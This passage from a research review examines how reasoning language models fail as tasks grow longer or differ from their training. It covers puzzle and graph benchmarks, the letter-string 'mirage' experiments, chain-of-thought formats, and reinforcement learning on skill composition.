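Here r is a noise rate, q is roughly the number of different ways to go wrong, and Γ and γ are the gamma function and its incomplete version. When q is 2, the formula reduces to a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). With r = 0.00001, accuracy is almost 100% at length 100, 92% at 200 and 46% at 400. Independent errors that gave 46% accuracy at length 400 would give 83% at length 100. The new formula thus predicts that accuracy stays nearly perfect over a long range of lengths and then falls steeply.

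They tested it on R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro with eight kinds of task and about 200,000 prompts. For the Tower of Hanoi, they scrambled the disk labels to exclude memorized solutions and supplied a rule that needs no planning. Under this rule, the position of the lowest 1 in the move's binary number determines which disk to move. For example, move 12 is 1100 in binary, and its lowest 1 is in the third place from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. Even with this rule, accuracy collapsed and followed the curve.

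The formula failed completely in one case, when Gemini 2.5 Pro added long numbers. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model used different methods for different lengths. When they made it follow one fixed procedure digit by digit, its results fitted the curve. This suggests that inconsistent methods are a second source of failure, separate from noise. A formula with two adjustable numbers can fit many falling curves, so the good fit alone does not establish the mechanism. A test of Gemini 2.5 Flash provides somewhat better evidence. When prompted to label every digit with its place value before multiplying, to tell similar digits apart, it did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt.

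Accumulated noise still can't explain failures on short puzzles. Models collapsed at Checker Jumping with four checkers of each color, which takes 24 moves, fewer than the 31 needed for the five-disk Tower of Hanoi. In the Tower of Hanoi the right move is always easy to find, but in Checker Jumping and River Crossing a legal move can lead to a dead end many moves later. Those two puzzles require planning, which the models were evidently worse at. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had few examples to learn from.

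### Paths through graphs

The Tower of Hanoi is an awkward test because its solutions grow fast. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepRD, a set of 2,220 problems in which the work needed to solve them grows much more slowly. Each prompt lists one-way links between numbered points, and the model has to find a route from one point to another.

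DeepRD measures difficulty by lookahead, the number of rounds of search needed to determine which first step is right. Suppose point 5 leads to points 3 and 4, point 3 leads to 6, and point 4 leads only to 1, a dead end. Someone going from 5 to 6 can't choose between 3 and 4 after looking one step ahead, but can after two, so the lookahead is 2. On the hard part of an older benchmark, NLGraph, where the average lookahead was below 2, R1 found the path 96% of the time and o3-mini 99%. DeepRD includes problems with lookaheads of up to 800.

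R1 and o3-mini stayed accurate at larger lookaheads than the conventional models did, but their accuracy dropped abruptly at lookaheads of around 100 to 200, and earlier when the starting point had more branches. Rameshkumar and colleagues could afford to run the larger o3 at only two sizes, 300 and 512, and it solved 10% of the problems with two branches and none with more. R1 and o3-mini rarely reached their token limits, and they wrote less as the problems got harder, as models had done on the Apple puzzles.

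Removing all the branches, so that every point led to only one other, helped but did not prevent a drop on long chains. Listing the links in the order of travel prevented the drop, and all the models scored almost perfectly. The answers were the same length in both cases, so the difficulty was in finding the right link in a long, shuffled list hundreds of times.

Rameshkumar and colleagues read 20 chains of thought in which R1 wrongly concluded that no route existed. In 15, it had overlooked a link in the prompt, and in the other five it had missed one of the branches at the start. After that, it usually reasoned correctly along the wrong branch. These lookup errors also fit imprecise attention better than a lack of knowledge about how to search.

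The same graphs also served as logic problems, with rules such as "if someone is a cat, then they are a mammal" but with invented words. The model only had to give the next step of the proof. R1 and o3 started to fail at much smaller lookaheads on these problems, between 10 and 64, and their accuracy eventually fell to chance, which is 50% with two branches and 25% with four.

Rameshkumar and colleagues then asked how often such sizes occur in practice. In a large graph of Wikidata facts and in a pool of 24 other real-world graphs, a lookahead of 100 is at the 99th percentile. They take this as a sign that models fail beyond the sizes typical of their training. A collection of mathematical proofs supports this claim much less well, because the median proof is 16 lines long and the 75th percentile is 32 lines, which makes the sizes at which the models failed quite ordinary. The actual training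 data is secret, so these collections are only a stand-in for it. The number of lines in a proof also differs from lookahead, because many lines follow directly from the one before. Models from 2026 have produced correct proofs thousands of lines long, with a checker to catch mistakes.

### Longer chains and wrong answers

More thinking often doesn't improve accuracy, though it should leave more opportunity to catch slips if those are why long tasks fail. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, had R1 solve each of the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME 50 times and sorted the chains of thought for each problem by length. For many problems, accuracy rose with length up to a point and then fell. The best length differed between problems.

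Multiplication showed the effect of size more clearly. R1 always succeeded with numbers of up to six digits, however long its chain of thought was, and almost always failed with numbers of more than twelve. Between seven and eleven digits, accuracy rose as the chains got longer, then dropped considerably in the longest ones. Marjanović and colleagues later found a similar best range of chain lengths in Qwen3 and OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss.

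Marjanović and colleagues suggest two causes. The model may start on a wrong approach and continue with it until it gives up, or it may find the right answer, wrongly reject it while checking, and settle on another. In the first case, the length results from the failure rather than causing it. Because R1 determined the length of each chain, the comparison can't show that stopping earlier would have corrected the failed attempts. They also warn against treating the comparison as evidence against test-time compute, since a hard problem may still need a long chain.

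A separate experiment controlled how many tokens R1 used on GSM8K's school math problems. Without a limit, R1 used 1,388 tokens on average, and cutting it off at about half that barely reduced its accuracy. Shojaee and colleagues saw the same waste on small puzzles, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet often found the solution early and then explored wrong ones.

### Newer models on large instances

Newer models still collapse in this way. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2 Thinking on three of the Apple puzzles and six others, such as Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. Accuracy was high on small instances but fell abruptly, often by more than 50%, at a size that depended on the puzzle. Longer chains of thought did not reliably help.

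An abrupt drop in performance isn't enough to show whether a model has a genuine algorithm or relies on shallow rules of thumb. Utsho and colleagues argue that it points to shallow rules, because a model with a genuine algorithm should get worse gradually. But in describing the Tower of Hanoi, they give the chance of success as p raised to the number of moves, and they note that this leads to a sharp collapse.

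*A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) reduced the size test to counting identical letters in a row separated by commas. Across 205 models, the typical one counted reliably up to about 50 letters and the best up to 627. Claude Fable 5 was almost always exact up to 317, and then its accuracy collapsed over a narrow range of lengths. Turning on reasoning did not change the median across 77 models that allowed it, although it used 224 times as many tokens.

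Of 47 wrong counts that Gemini 3.7 Flash gave beyond its limit, 32 were exactly 100 too low, with the last two digits correct. Small independent slips would not produce this pattern.

Dai and Fan think reasoning fails to help because a chain of thought works as memory only when each note refers to something the model can find again. A note such as "150 so far" is useless if nothing distinguishes the 150th letter from the 151st. They also tested three models on tasks whose current state has a name, such as following a chain of references from one item to the next. With reasoning on, those models handled lengths up to several times their counting limits. Raju and Netrapalli likewise attribute the problem to long runs of similar tokens. A model's limit on one kind of large problem is therefore a poor guide to its limit on another, even when both take the same number of steps.

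## Supervised training on data the experimenters control

When researchers test models on puzzles and graphs, they are uncertain how often problems of each size occurred in the training data. They avoid this uncertainty by training a model on artificial data, because they can leave out one length, one letter or one combination of operations and then test the model on it. Most of these experiments use supervised training on program-generated solutions.

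### Two operations on strings of letters

The best-known experiment of this kind is the "mirage" study, which Zhao and colleagues released in August 2025 and the Association for Computational Linguistics published in July 2026. Each problem consists of a string, such as APPL, and labels for the operations to perform on it. F1 shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet, wrapping from Z to A, and F2 moves the first letter to the end. Given APPL F1 F2, the model has to write the intermediate string NCCY and then the answer, CCYN. The prompt doesn't explain the labels, so the model has to learn their meaning from examples.

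The models scored 100% on combinations of operations that appeared in their training data, but on new combinations they almost never got both the intermediate string and the answer right.

| Combinations in training | Combination in the test | Intermediate string correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 F1, F1 F2, F2 F1 | F2 F2 | 100% | 0.01% |
| F1 F2, F2 F1, F2 F2 | F1 F1 | 100% | 0.01% |
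| F1 F2 | F2 F1 | 0% | 100% |
| F2 F1 | F1 F2 | 0% | 100% |

In the first two rows, the model carried out the first operation correctly but then applied the wrong second operation. A model trained only on F1 F2 made the same mistake with HUSP F1 F1. It correctly wrote UHFC, but then replaced the remaining F1 with F2 and answered HFCU. A second F1 would have restored HUSP. The training data made such mistakes easy to learn. In the first row, every training problem that began with F2 continued with F1, so a model could solve those problems without using the second label.

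Even the 0.01% was luck, because a few strings give the same result when the model chooses the wrong operation. For example, both operations turn ANAN into NANA. Of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, 26 have this pattern, or about 0.006%, which rounds to 0.01%.

In the last two rows, the answers are correct but the steps are wrong. F1 and F2 give the same result in either order, so a model that always applies F1 first still gets from APPL to CCYN, although the problem asked for F2 first. To prevent correct answers from steps in the wrong order, Zhao and colleagues added an operation that reverses the string. Moving the first letter of APPL to the end and then reversing gives ALPP, while reversing first gives PPAL. Models trained on one order scored zero on the other.

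When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on data that included unseen combinations, it learned them quickly even though they made up only about 0.015% of the data. The researchers call this a patch that slightly widens what counts as familiar. But a model that had only memorized strings couldn't have learned a new combination for so many strings from so few examples. Their model had probably learned the operations in a reusable form and still had to learn to follow the second label.

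That form also had limits. Accuracy again fell to zero when the test strings contained familiar letters in a new order, and a small amount of fine-tuning helped only if the new strings were close to the old ones.

### From A–M to N–Z

In another test, Zhao and colleagues trained a model on strings made of the letters A to M and tested it on strings made of N to Z. One problem was NNNQ F2 F1, which means moving the first letter to the end, giving NNQN, and then shifting each letter 13 places in the alphabet, giving AADA. The model instead wrote AACE and then NNPR.

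The model's second step applied F1 correctly to the wrong string, since F1 turns A into N, C into P and E into R. The mistake was in the first step, where the model wrote letters from the half of the alphabet it had trained on instead of rearranging the letters it was given. This is a real failure to generalize, because moving the first letter to the end works the same way for any letters.

F1 alone would have been a less fair test. It turns every letter from A to M into one from N to Z, so a single application never shows what happens to N. A model without pre-training also has no information about the order of the alphabet, so the examples fit a list of 13 unrelated pairs as well as they fit a rule that continues from Z to A. A person learning the same task with unfamiliar symbols couldn't work out the missing pairs either.

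### Changes in length and format

Models trained only on four-letter strings never produced a fully correct solution for strings of two, three, five or six letters. For IGLLQ F1 F2, the correct answer is TYYDV, but the model answered TYYV, which has four letters like the strings in its training data. Performance improved when Zhao and colleagues packed the training text differently to include a range of lengths.

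The number of operations mattered just as much. After fine-tuning on two-operation problems, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-14B solved all problems with two operations, none with one and at most 0.26% of those with three. When one of the smaller models was asked to apply F1 once to AABD, it padded its reasoning with extra letters until it was about as long as a two-step solution.

To test a change in format, Zhao and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced symbols in the question. With 5% of this noise, accuracy fell from 100% to 32.3% for Llama and 10.0% for Qwen. At 30% it was close to zero. This test is harder to interpret than the others, because deleting one of two operation labels also turns a two-step problem into a one-step one.

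### What the theory assumes

Zhao and colleagues argue that error grows with the discrepancy between training and test data, and they base this on their upper bound on the test error. In full, the bound says that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R_test ≤ R_train + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

Here R_test is the expected error on test problems, R_train is the average error on the n training examples, B is the largest possible error on one problem, and Δ is the total variation distance between the two distributions. The theorem assumes the training examples are drawn independently from one distribution. Its proof also treats the model as fixed before the examples are drawn, although training fits the model to them. A model that memorized its examples would have no training error and could still do badly on new problems from the same distribution.

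The bound also can't explain the experiments. If a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right one as 0, the bound guarantees nothing once the distance reaches 0.5, and a test with only new combinations or new lengths has a distance of 1.

A second theorem deals with similarity more directly. It gives each problem a novelty score T, which adds up the unfamiliar letters, the unfamiliar operations and whether the whole combination is new, each with its own weight. Above a threshold τ, the chance of a correct solution is at most

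exp(−κ(T − τ))

where κ is a positive constant. The proof assumes that each novelty independently multiplies the chance of success by a fixed factor below 1. If every new letter halves the chance, for example, four new letters leave at most a sixteenth of it. The exponential decline is therefore built into the assumption. In the experiments, one new combination was enough to bring exact accuracy from 100% to almost zero. The decline was gradual only on measures that give partial credit. The share of symbols that needed correcting rose from 13% for a new combination of known operations to 30% for entirely new ones.

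### Do small imitators say anything about reasoning models?

Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, makes the main objections in a blog post, *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?* The experiment he discusses used a model with about 600,000 parameters, which he considers far too small to reason. He also argues that applying fixed operations in order is computation, whereas reasoning means choosing between approaches and dropping one that isn't working. Reasoning models do this with words such as "wait", but a chain of letter strings doesn't allow it. He also points out that people rely on templates and do badly outside their own field, yet the study compares the models with an ideal reasoner rather than with people.

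The current version of the study partly addresses the objection about size. Zhao and colleagues trained models from scratch with up to 3 billion parameters and found the same pattern. When they fine-tuned larger pre-trained models, Llama 3 8B solved 8.5% of problems with a new combination of known operations, and Qwen3-14B solved 0.01%. But the fine-tuning used about three million examples in one rigid format (24,000 steps of 128 examples each). Such training could make a flexible model rigid, so the result doesn't show what Qwen3 could have done if someone had explained the operations to it instead.

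The other objections still apply. Zhao and colleagues did not test people or train any model with reinforcement learning, and they concede that letter strings may not capture the richness of natural language. They also cite a Gemini model that reasoned that 1776 was a leap year but then concluded that it was a normal one. The Decoder tried the question on GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro for its article *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic*, and both answered correctly, though a single question is weak evidence either way.

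Later experiments with reinforcement learning on artificial tasks have had mixed results. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), a small model rewarded only for its final answers solved problems with more steps than any in its training. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that adding reinforcement learning to supervised training slowed the drop in accuracy as chains grew longer. However, *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) finds that a strategy learned this way can collapse on unfamiliar problems.

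### Writing out every step

Supervised training doesn't always fail as completely as it did on the letter strings. *Beyond In-Distribution Success* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares models trained on answers alone with models trained on answers and written steps. One task is to count the routes to a numbered position, moving one, two or three places at a time and avoiding forbidden positions. Suppose the goal is position 4 and position 2 is forbidden. There is one way to reach position 1, none to reach position 2, and 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 ways to reach position 3, including the direct move from the start. That gives 2 + 0 + 1 = 3 ways to reach position 4. However long the path is, the count for each allowed position is the sum of the three previous counts.

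The second task is to find the length of the longest increasing subsequence. For the sequence 3, 1, 4, 2, 5, the answer is 3, the length of 1, 2, 5. In the third task, the model works out equations from observed values and applies them to new ones, and the test changes the number of variables or equations. Wang and colleagues trained small models from scratch for the first two tasks and fine-tuned Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini for the third.

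| Task | Answers only: familiar problems | Answers only: shifted problems | With steps: familiar problems | With steps: shifted problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting routes | 83% | 21% | 100% | 81% |
| Increasing subsequence | 97% | 14% | 99.5% | 75% |
| Equations, first shift | 39% | 2% | 100% | 96% |
| Equations, second shift | 49% | 13% | 95% | 91% |

More data did not make up for missing steps. Even with ten million examples, models trained on answers alone reached only about 30% accuracy on shifted problems. The training solutions also had to include nearly all the steps. Accuracy on shifted problems fell when Wang and colleagues randomly deleted steps from the solutions, leaving only 30% or 50% of them.

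Repeating the relevant information at each step also helped, so that the model didn't have to look far back for it. In the first version of the equation task, accuracy on shifted problems was about 95% with these reminders and 13% without. However, the model without reminders scored only 44% on its training problems, so it had not learned the task properly.

These results are less surprising because two of the tests stayed inside the range of the training data. Wang and colleagues trained models on sequences of 4 and 16 numbers and tested them on 10, and trained models on paths of 20 and 40 positions and tested them on 30. Those models had to handle a length between two they had seen, whereas Zhao and colleagues trained on a single length and tested on shorter and longer ones. The solutions to the letter puzzles included every step, so complete steps alone are not enough for models to generalize.

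### Finding a route on larger maps

In a paper presented at an ICML 2026 workshop, *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs*, Neuhaus, Tanchotikul and colleagues had models guide a player to a treasure on a square grid without falling into a hole. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,000 maps from 3×3 to 6×6 and tested it beyond the training range, on maps up to 10×10. An earlier study, *Can Large Language Models be Good Path Planners?* (2023), fine-tuned models on 6×6 grids and found that they managed 5×5 grids but did poorly on 7×7.

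Neuhaus and colleagues varied how the chain of thought described the route. On one 3×3 map, the player starts in the middle of the bottom row, with the treasure in the middle of the top row and a hole between them. A narrated chain puts the reasoning in sentences, such as that the way up is blocked and the player will go left instead. A chain of coordinates gives the player's position after each move and the positions of the treasure and the holes. A third kind copies A*, a standard search algorithm, by listing the squares it has explored and those it has yet to explore. In the results below, the question also gave the map as coordinates.

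| Chain of thought | Familiar map sizes | Larger maps | Larger maps with a more distant treasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 60% | 7% |
| Narration | 91% | 59% | 9% |
| Coordinates | 93% | 88% | 75% |
| Coordinates and narration | 95% | 92% | 83% |
| A* search | 98% | 89% | 74% |

The treasure could still be close to the player on larger maps, but in the last column it was at least six squares away horizontally or vertically, farther than on any training map. At that distance, narration alone was almost useless, while chains that kept track of the player's position remained accurate. The formats differed little on familiar maps, so a test on only those maps would have missed the difference.

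Training on more varied solutions also helped. In a separate test, Neuhaus and colleagues kept all maps at 10×10 and changed only the distance to the treasure. Accuracy at the new distances rose from 55% to 85% when they trained the model on every shortest route for each map instead of just one, using the same maps.

The models still had trouble with winding routes. On the small map with the blocked path, the player has to go left, up, up and right, which takes three directions. Such routes were rare in training. With A* chains, accuracy on larger maps was 48% when the shortest route needed three directions, 17% when it needed four, and only 1% when it needed eight turns. Fine-tuning on another 1,000 maps with four-direction routes raised the four-direction accuracy from 17% to 55%. Training on the steps of a general algorithm had therefore not taught the model to solve every map.

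Neuhaus and colleagues repeated the experiment with three small Qwen3.5 models from 2026. Models trained on A* chains again generalized well, and the 4-billion-parameter model solved 89% of the problems at the new distances on 10×10 maps. The 2-billion-parameter model solved 64% of those problems before any fine-tuning. Training on coordinates and narration lowered its score to 37%, while training on A* chains raised it to 76%. This is direct evidence that narrow supervised training can damage a model's ability to generalize, though the other two models improved with both kinds of chain.

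### Broad tasks and deep tasks

Models that write out their reasoning can also do worse than models that answer immediately. To find out when, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, generated over 23 million statements in propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if"), each with a Lean proof that it is true or false. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models either to write the proof and then the verdict, or to give the verdict immediately. They trained the models on statements with proofs up to the median length and tested them on statements with longer proofs.

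The title refers to the shapes of two kinds of bread. Boule-shaped tasks are broad and shallow, with many different statements that mostly have fairly short proofs. Baguette-shaped tasks are narrow, with little variety, and can be very deep. Tong and colleagues used two sets of each shape:

| Set of statements | Shape | More accurate on longer proofs |
|---|---|---|
| All of propositional logic | Broad | Usually models that write proofs |
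| Statements using only "if … then" | Broad | Usually models that write proofs |
| Checks whether a given statement appears in a list joined by "or" | Narrow | Models that answer directly |
| Pigeonhole problems | Narrow and very deep | Models that answer directly |

The pigeonhole principle says that if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons must share a hole. In Tong and colleagues' version, each pigeon may use only some of the holes, and the proofs can grow exponentially. On this problem, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did up to 50 percentage points better when it answered directly.

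Models that wrote proofs gave fewer wrong verdicts overall, so the proofs did not make them worse at logic as such. But on deep problems they often never reached a verdict, which can't happen with a model that answers immediately. Tong and colleagues also checked some of the generated proofs in Lean and found that a correct verdict did not always come with a valid proof.

They then looked for the same reversal in a task simple enough to analyse mathematically. The task has B separate chains of symbols, each in a fixed order, and the model has to say whether one symbol leads to another. A tiny one-layer model trains on pairs that are close together and is tested on pairs farther apart. If it answers directly, its accuracy on distant pairs falls roughly as 1/B². If it first lists all the symbols in one of the chains, its accuracy stays high however many chains there are. The list is the same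 length for near and distant pairs, so when the model answers after writing it, a distant pair resembles the training pairs.

On long chains, however, the direct model does better. The greatest depth it can learn grows in proportion to H, the width of the network, but with written lists the greatest depth grows only as √H. Doubling the width thus doubles the greatest depth for direct answers and multiplies it by about 1.4 for lists. As a list gets longer, the one symbol that matters has less influence on the final answer.

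The Kempner Institute's November 2026 summary gives this dilution as the likely reason long reasoning hurts. The paper is more cautious because the larger models failed mainly by not finishing their proofs, which the one-layer analysis doesn't cover. All the larger models also learned from fixed proofs written by a search program. A model trained by reinforcement learning can change how it reasons and how much it writes, so it may be able to avoid proofs that never end.

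## Reinforcement learning on new combinations and new strategies

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own solutions, so it could in principle find a method that no example contains. Sun and colleagues tested this with OMEGA, a set of problems in arithmetic, algebra, combinatorics, number theory, geometry and logic that require about as much knowledge as the AIME. They trained two Qwen models on some of these problems, then tested them on three other kinds: harder cases, such as a dodecagon after training on an octagon; combinations of skills practiced separately, such as finding the common divisor of two polynomials; and problems that call for a different method, such as counting words by subtraction. The three kinds follow the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's classification of creativity.

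### Gains on OMEGA

The main model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a conventional model from 2024. For each experiment, it was trained with GRPO on 1,000 problems from the two easiest levels.

| Test | Problems | Change on familiar problems | Change on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder cases | Zebra puzzles | +61 points | +53 points |
| Harder cases | Geometry | +31 points | +8 points |
| Combined skills | Rotated polygons and letter patterns | Nearly +70 and +16 points | +15 points |
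| Changed strategy | Rank of a matrix | +56 points | −30 points |

Training helped with harder problems in most subjects, though less than with familiar ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained an average of 51 points on familiar problems and 24 on harder ones. More training did not always improve accuracy on harder problems. For greatest common divisor problems, where the level depends on the size of the answer, accuracy at level 5 stayed at 3% after training on levels 1 to 4.

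Training helped much less with combined skills. In most pairings, accuracy on the combined problems rose by only a few points, and for greatest common divisors of polynomials it did not rise at all. Even the largest gain, from 5% to 20%, is uncertain because each pairing had only 20 to 50 test problems, so a 15-point gain means three to eight more problems solved.

Sun and colleagues deliberately left out combined problems that a model could solve by using one skill after the other. One pairing joins distances in drawings of circles with intersections of graphs. In the combined problem, a circle of radius 4 has its center at (t, t²) at time t, and the model has to find when the circle first rests on the horizontal axis. The center must then be 4 units above the axis, so t² = 4 and t = 2. The algebra is easy, but the practice problems shown for this pairing contain no moving circles, so the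 model has to discover how the two skills connect.

A model also can't combine a skill that it hasn't learned. After training, the 7-billion-parameter model solved roughly 80% of the polygon rotations but only 22% of the letter-pattern problems. If a combined problem required one success at each skill, and the two successes were independent, the model would solve about 18% of the combined problems (0.8 × 0.22). It solved 20%. The low score in this pairing may therefore come from the model's weakness at letter patterns rather than from an inability to combine the two skills.

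The changed-strategy tests were the hardest. In one, the model was trained to find the rank of a matrix, the number of independent rows, by eliminating entries step by step. The test included a matrix of any size with a 1 wherever the row and column numbers add up to an even number and a 0 elsewhere. Such a matrix has only two different rows, so its rank is 2. The model's accuracy in this setting fell from 70% before training to about 40% afterwards. In most other settings it stayed near zero. The only notable gain, 10 points, came from simple variants where the old method still worked.

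Sun and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning struggles to produce new strategies without earlier exposure to them. However, their training used problems that a familiar method could solve, so the model got no extra reward for finding another. They also tested only small models, with 1,000 practice problems. The far larger models behind the proofs of 2026 found constructions that experts had not expected. Even in 2025, o3-mini and o4-mini did well on OMEGA's combined matrix and polynomial problems without extra training, although they struggled with some of the problems that required a new strategy.

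### Practice on pairs of functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, had more success teaching a model to combine skills. They wrote 25 functions that transform strings and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. For example, if func_15 reversed a string and func_16 removed its vowels, func_16(func_15(planet)) would be tnlp.

They trained Llama 3.1 8B in two stages. In the first, the model wrote solutions with the functions' definitions in the prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the correct solutions with the definitions removed, so that it memorized what each name stood for. In the second, they trained it with reinforcement learning on prompts that gave only the functions' names, and rewarded only correct final answers. The test problems used a different group of functions from the practice problems, so the model could not pass by remembering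 particular pairs.

Training on single functions did not teach the model to combine them. It solved about 90% of problems with one function, under 25% with two and almost none with three. After training on combinations of two, it solved 64% of problems with two functions, about 30% with three and 15% with four, although it had never been trained on more than two.

The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned Countdown's basic skills but had never practiced combining them solved 35% of the three-level problems after practice on pairs of string functions. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown directly. The models generalized to more numbers and to new arrangements of the operations, but they remained weak on expressions such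 as 3 × (2 + (9 − 5)), where the first operation written is the last one calculated.

The results depended on the training method as well as the problems. When Yuan and colleagues instead repeatedly fine-tuned the same starting model on its own correct solutions to the same pairs, it solved only 15% of the new pairs and at most 2.6% of the problems with three functions. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) found a similar difference in a model trained on chains of symbol replacements, where this kind of fine-tuning improved performance early but the gains then leveled off. One possible reason is that this fine-tuning uses only correct solutions, whereas GRPO also makes wrong ones less probable.

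The model still combined functions imperfectly. If it applied each function with 90% accuracy and its errors were independent, it would solve 73% (0.9³) of the three-function problems, but it solved only 30%. Yuan and colleagues found that after training on pairs, 55% of the remaining failures were mistakes in applying a single function. Errors such as ignoring one of the functions had become much less common.

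### Why some combinations transfer

Yuan and colleagues suggest that the models in OMEGA failed because their training never rewarded combining skills. Their own model failed in the same way after training on single functions, which supports this explanation.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found the same pattern in Qwen3-4B, OLMo 3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. In one of their tasks, the model starts with the list [1, 2, 3], inserts 4 at position 2, deletes position 0 and then inserts 5 at position 1. Counting positions from zero, the list becomes [1, 2, 4, 3], then [2, 4, 3], then [2, 5, 4, 3]. Training on single operations improved performance on those operations but did not reliably help with sequences, whereas the same number of training steps on sequences improved both. He, Li and colleagues attribute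 this to early mistakes, which carry through to every later step, and to the intermediate lists in a sequence, which training on single operations may not cover.

Training on combinations also helps with less artificial problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) links pairs of existing training problems by making the answer to one an input to the other. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on such pairs solved 69% of chains of three problems, compared with 40% when trained on separate problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78% and 58%.

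But a model can sometimes combine skills it learned only separately. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduced DELTA, a collection of programming problems that extends OMEGA's three tests. In one family, the model writes a program that computes where a ball will be after bouncing inside a polygon for a given time. Qwen3-4B-Instruct was trained on six features separately, including gravity, a rotating box and a moving box. Before training, it solved almost no problems that combined features. Afterwards, it solved 60% to 70% of those that combined, for example, a moving box with gravity.

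| Experiment | Combinations in practice | How the skills combine in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMEGA | None | An idea connects two kinds of mathematics problem | Little or no gain in most pairings |
| String functions, first version | None | One function's output is the next one's input | Almost no success with three functions |
| String functions, second version | Pairs | One function's output is the next one's input | About 30% with three functions |
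| DELTA's bouncing balls | None | Parts of one program work together | 60% to 70% |

Sun and colleagues attribute the difference between DELTA and OMEGA to the kind of combination involved. In DELTA, a programmer can add code for gravity to code for a moving box, but OMEGA's combined problems often need a new reasoning step. Another likely reason is that a computer runs the finished program, whereas with string functions the model has to carry out every function itself and can make a mistake in each.

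Reinforcement learning on combinations also requires a model that sometimes solves them. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems worked well when earlier supervised examples had included chains of two, but brought no improvement when those examples had contained only separate problems. This conflicts with the string-function result, perhaps because the practice problems differed. Yuan and colleagues started with pairs, while *Select and Improve* used chains of three to five, on which a model that can't chain problems would almost never earn a reward.

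*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) goes further, reporting that supervised examples created the ability to combine steps and reinforcement learning only maintained it. The experiments tested program writing in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters. A handful of examples with no shortcut was enough to create the ability, while about ten times as much data that allowed shortcuts had no effect. Zhao and colleagues' letter-string models may have failed for a similar reason, since some of their training sets let a model ignore the second operation label.

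### Getting to a first success

Sun and colleagues also used DELTA to test whether reinforcement learning can teach a model a method when it initially never succeeds. They wrote new problems inspired by Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build machines that sort robots by the colored tape they carry. They invented a text language for describing the machines, in which one kind of component removes a color from the front of the tape and another adds a color to the end. In the HAS family of problems, a machine must accept tapes that contain a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

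Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these problems even with 128 attempts at each, so rewarding only fully correct machines taught it nothing. The researchers instead began by rewarding the share of test cases that each machine handled correctly. The model improved at first but leveled off after about 100 steps, with almost no machine fully correct. They then rewarded only fully correct machines. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1% passed, and then accuracy suddenly rose to nearly 100%, a late jump that researchers call grokking.

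On a harder family of Manufactoria problems, the model never built a fully correct machine, even with partial credit. Practice on easier families could replace partial credit, but families of similar difficulty did not all help. Practice at matching color patterns prepared the model for HAS problems, while practice at treating colors as binary digits and comparing the resulting numbers did not.

The trained model's programs for bouncing balls solved 70% to 85% of problems at the level it had practiced, but only 15% to 50% two levels higher and under 10% three levels higher. They solved almost none in which the ball followed a special path, such as bouncing straight up and down forever. Sun and colleagues count these as changed-strategy problems, but a fully general simulator should also handle a ball that moves straight up and down, so some of the failures may come from faulty programs rather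 than a missing strategy.

### A strategy that disappears on harder problems

A model can also learn a good strategy and then stop using it. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Ziqi Pang and Yu-Xiong Wang reversed the string-function task. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a function's Python code and an output, and asked for two inputs that produce that output. Most of the functions' outputs have several valid inputs. For example, one function replaces each digit with the difference between it and the next, ignoring the sign and pairing the last digit with the first. The inputs 20, 31 and 42 all produce 22, because the two digits in each differ by 2. A program checked the model's answers by running the function on them.

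The model can solve such a problem by derivation, using equations to work out most of the digits, or by enumeration, guessing complete strings and checking each one. Pang and Wang used a Gemini model to classify the chains of thought, and its labels matched human labels in 96% of a sample of 100.

The model practiced on 18 functions with outputs of four to six digits. On six new functions of the same kind, it reached about 90% accuracy and used derivation in 85% of its answers. Pang and Wang then made the problems harder in four ways:

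- They asked for three to six inputs instead of two.
- They used outputs of six to ten digits.
- They made both of these changes together.
- They used functions whose output is one digit longer or shorter than the input.

Accuracy stayed above 80% when the model only had to find more inputs. On the other three tests, it used derivation in fewer than half of its answers. In most failures, it kept guessing until it ran out of tokens. On functions that change the length, accuracy fell to 6%. Pang and Wang treat this as a failure to generalize a strategy, because the model had just shown that it could derive answers and its high score on ordinary problems did not come from a loophole in the reward.

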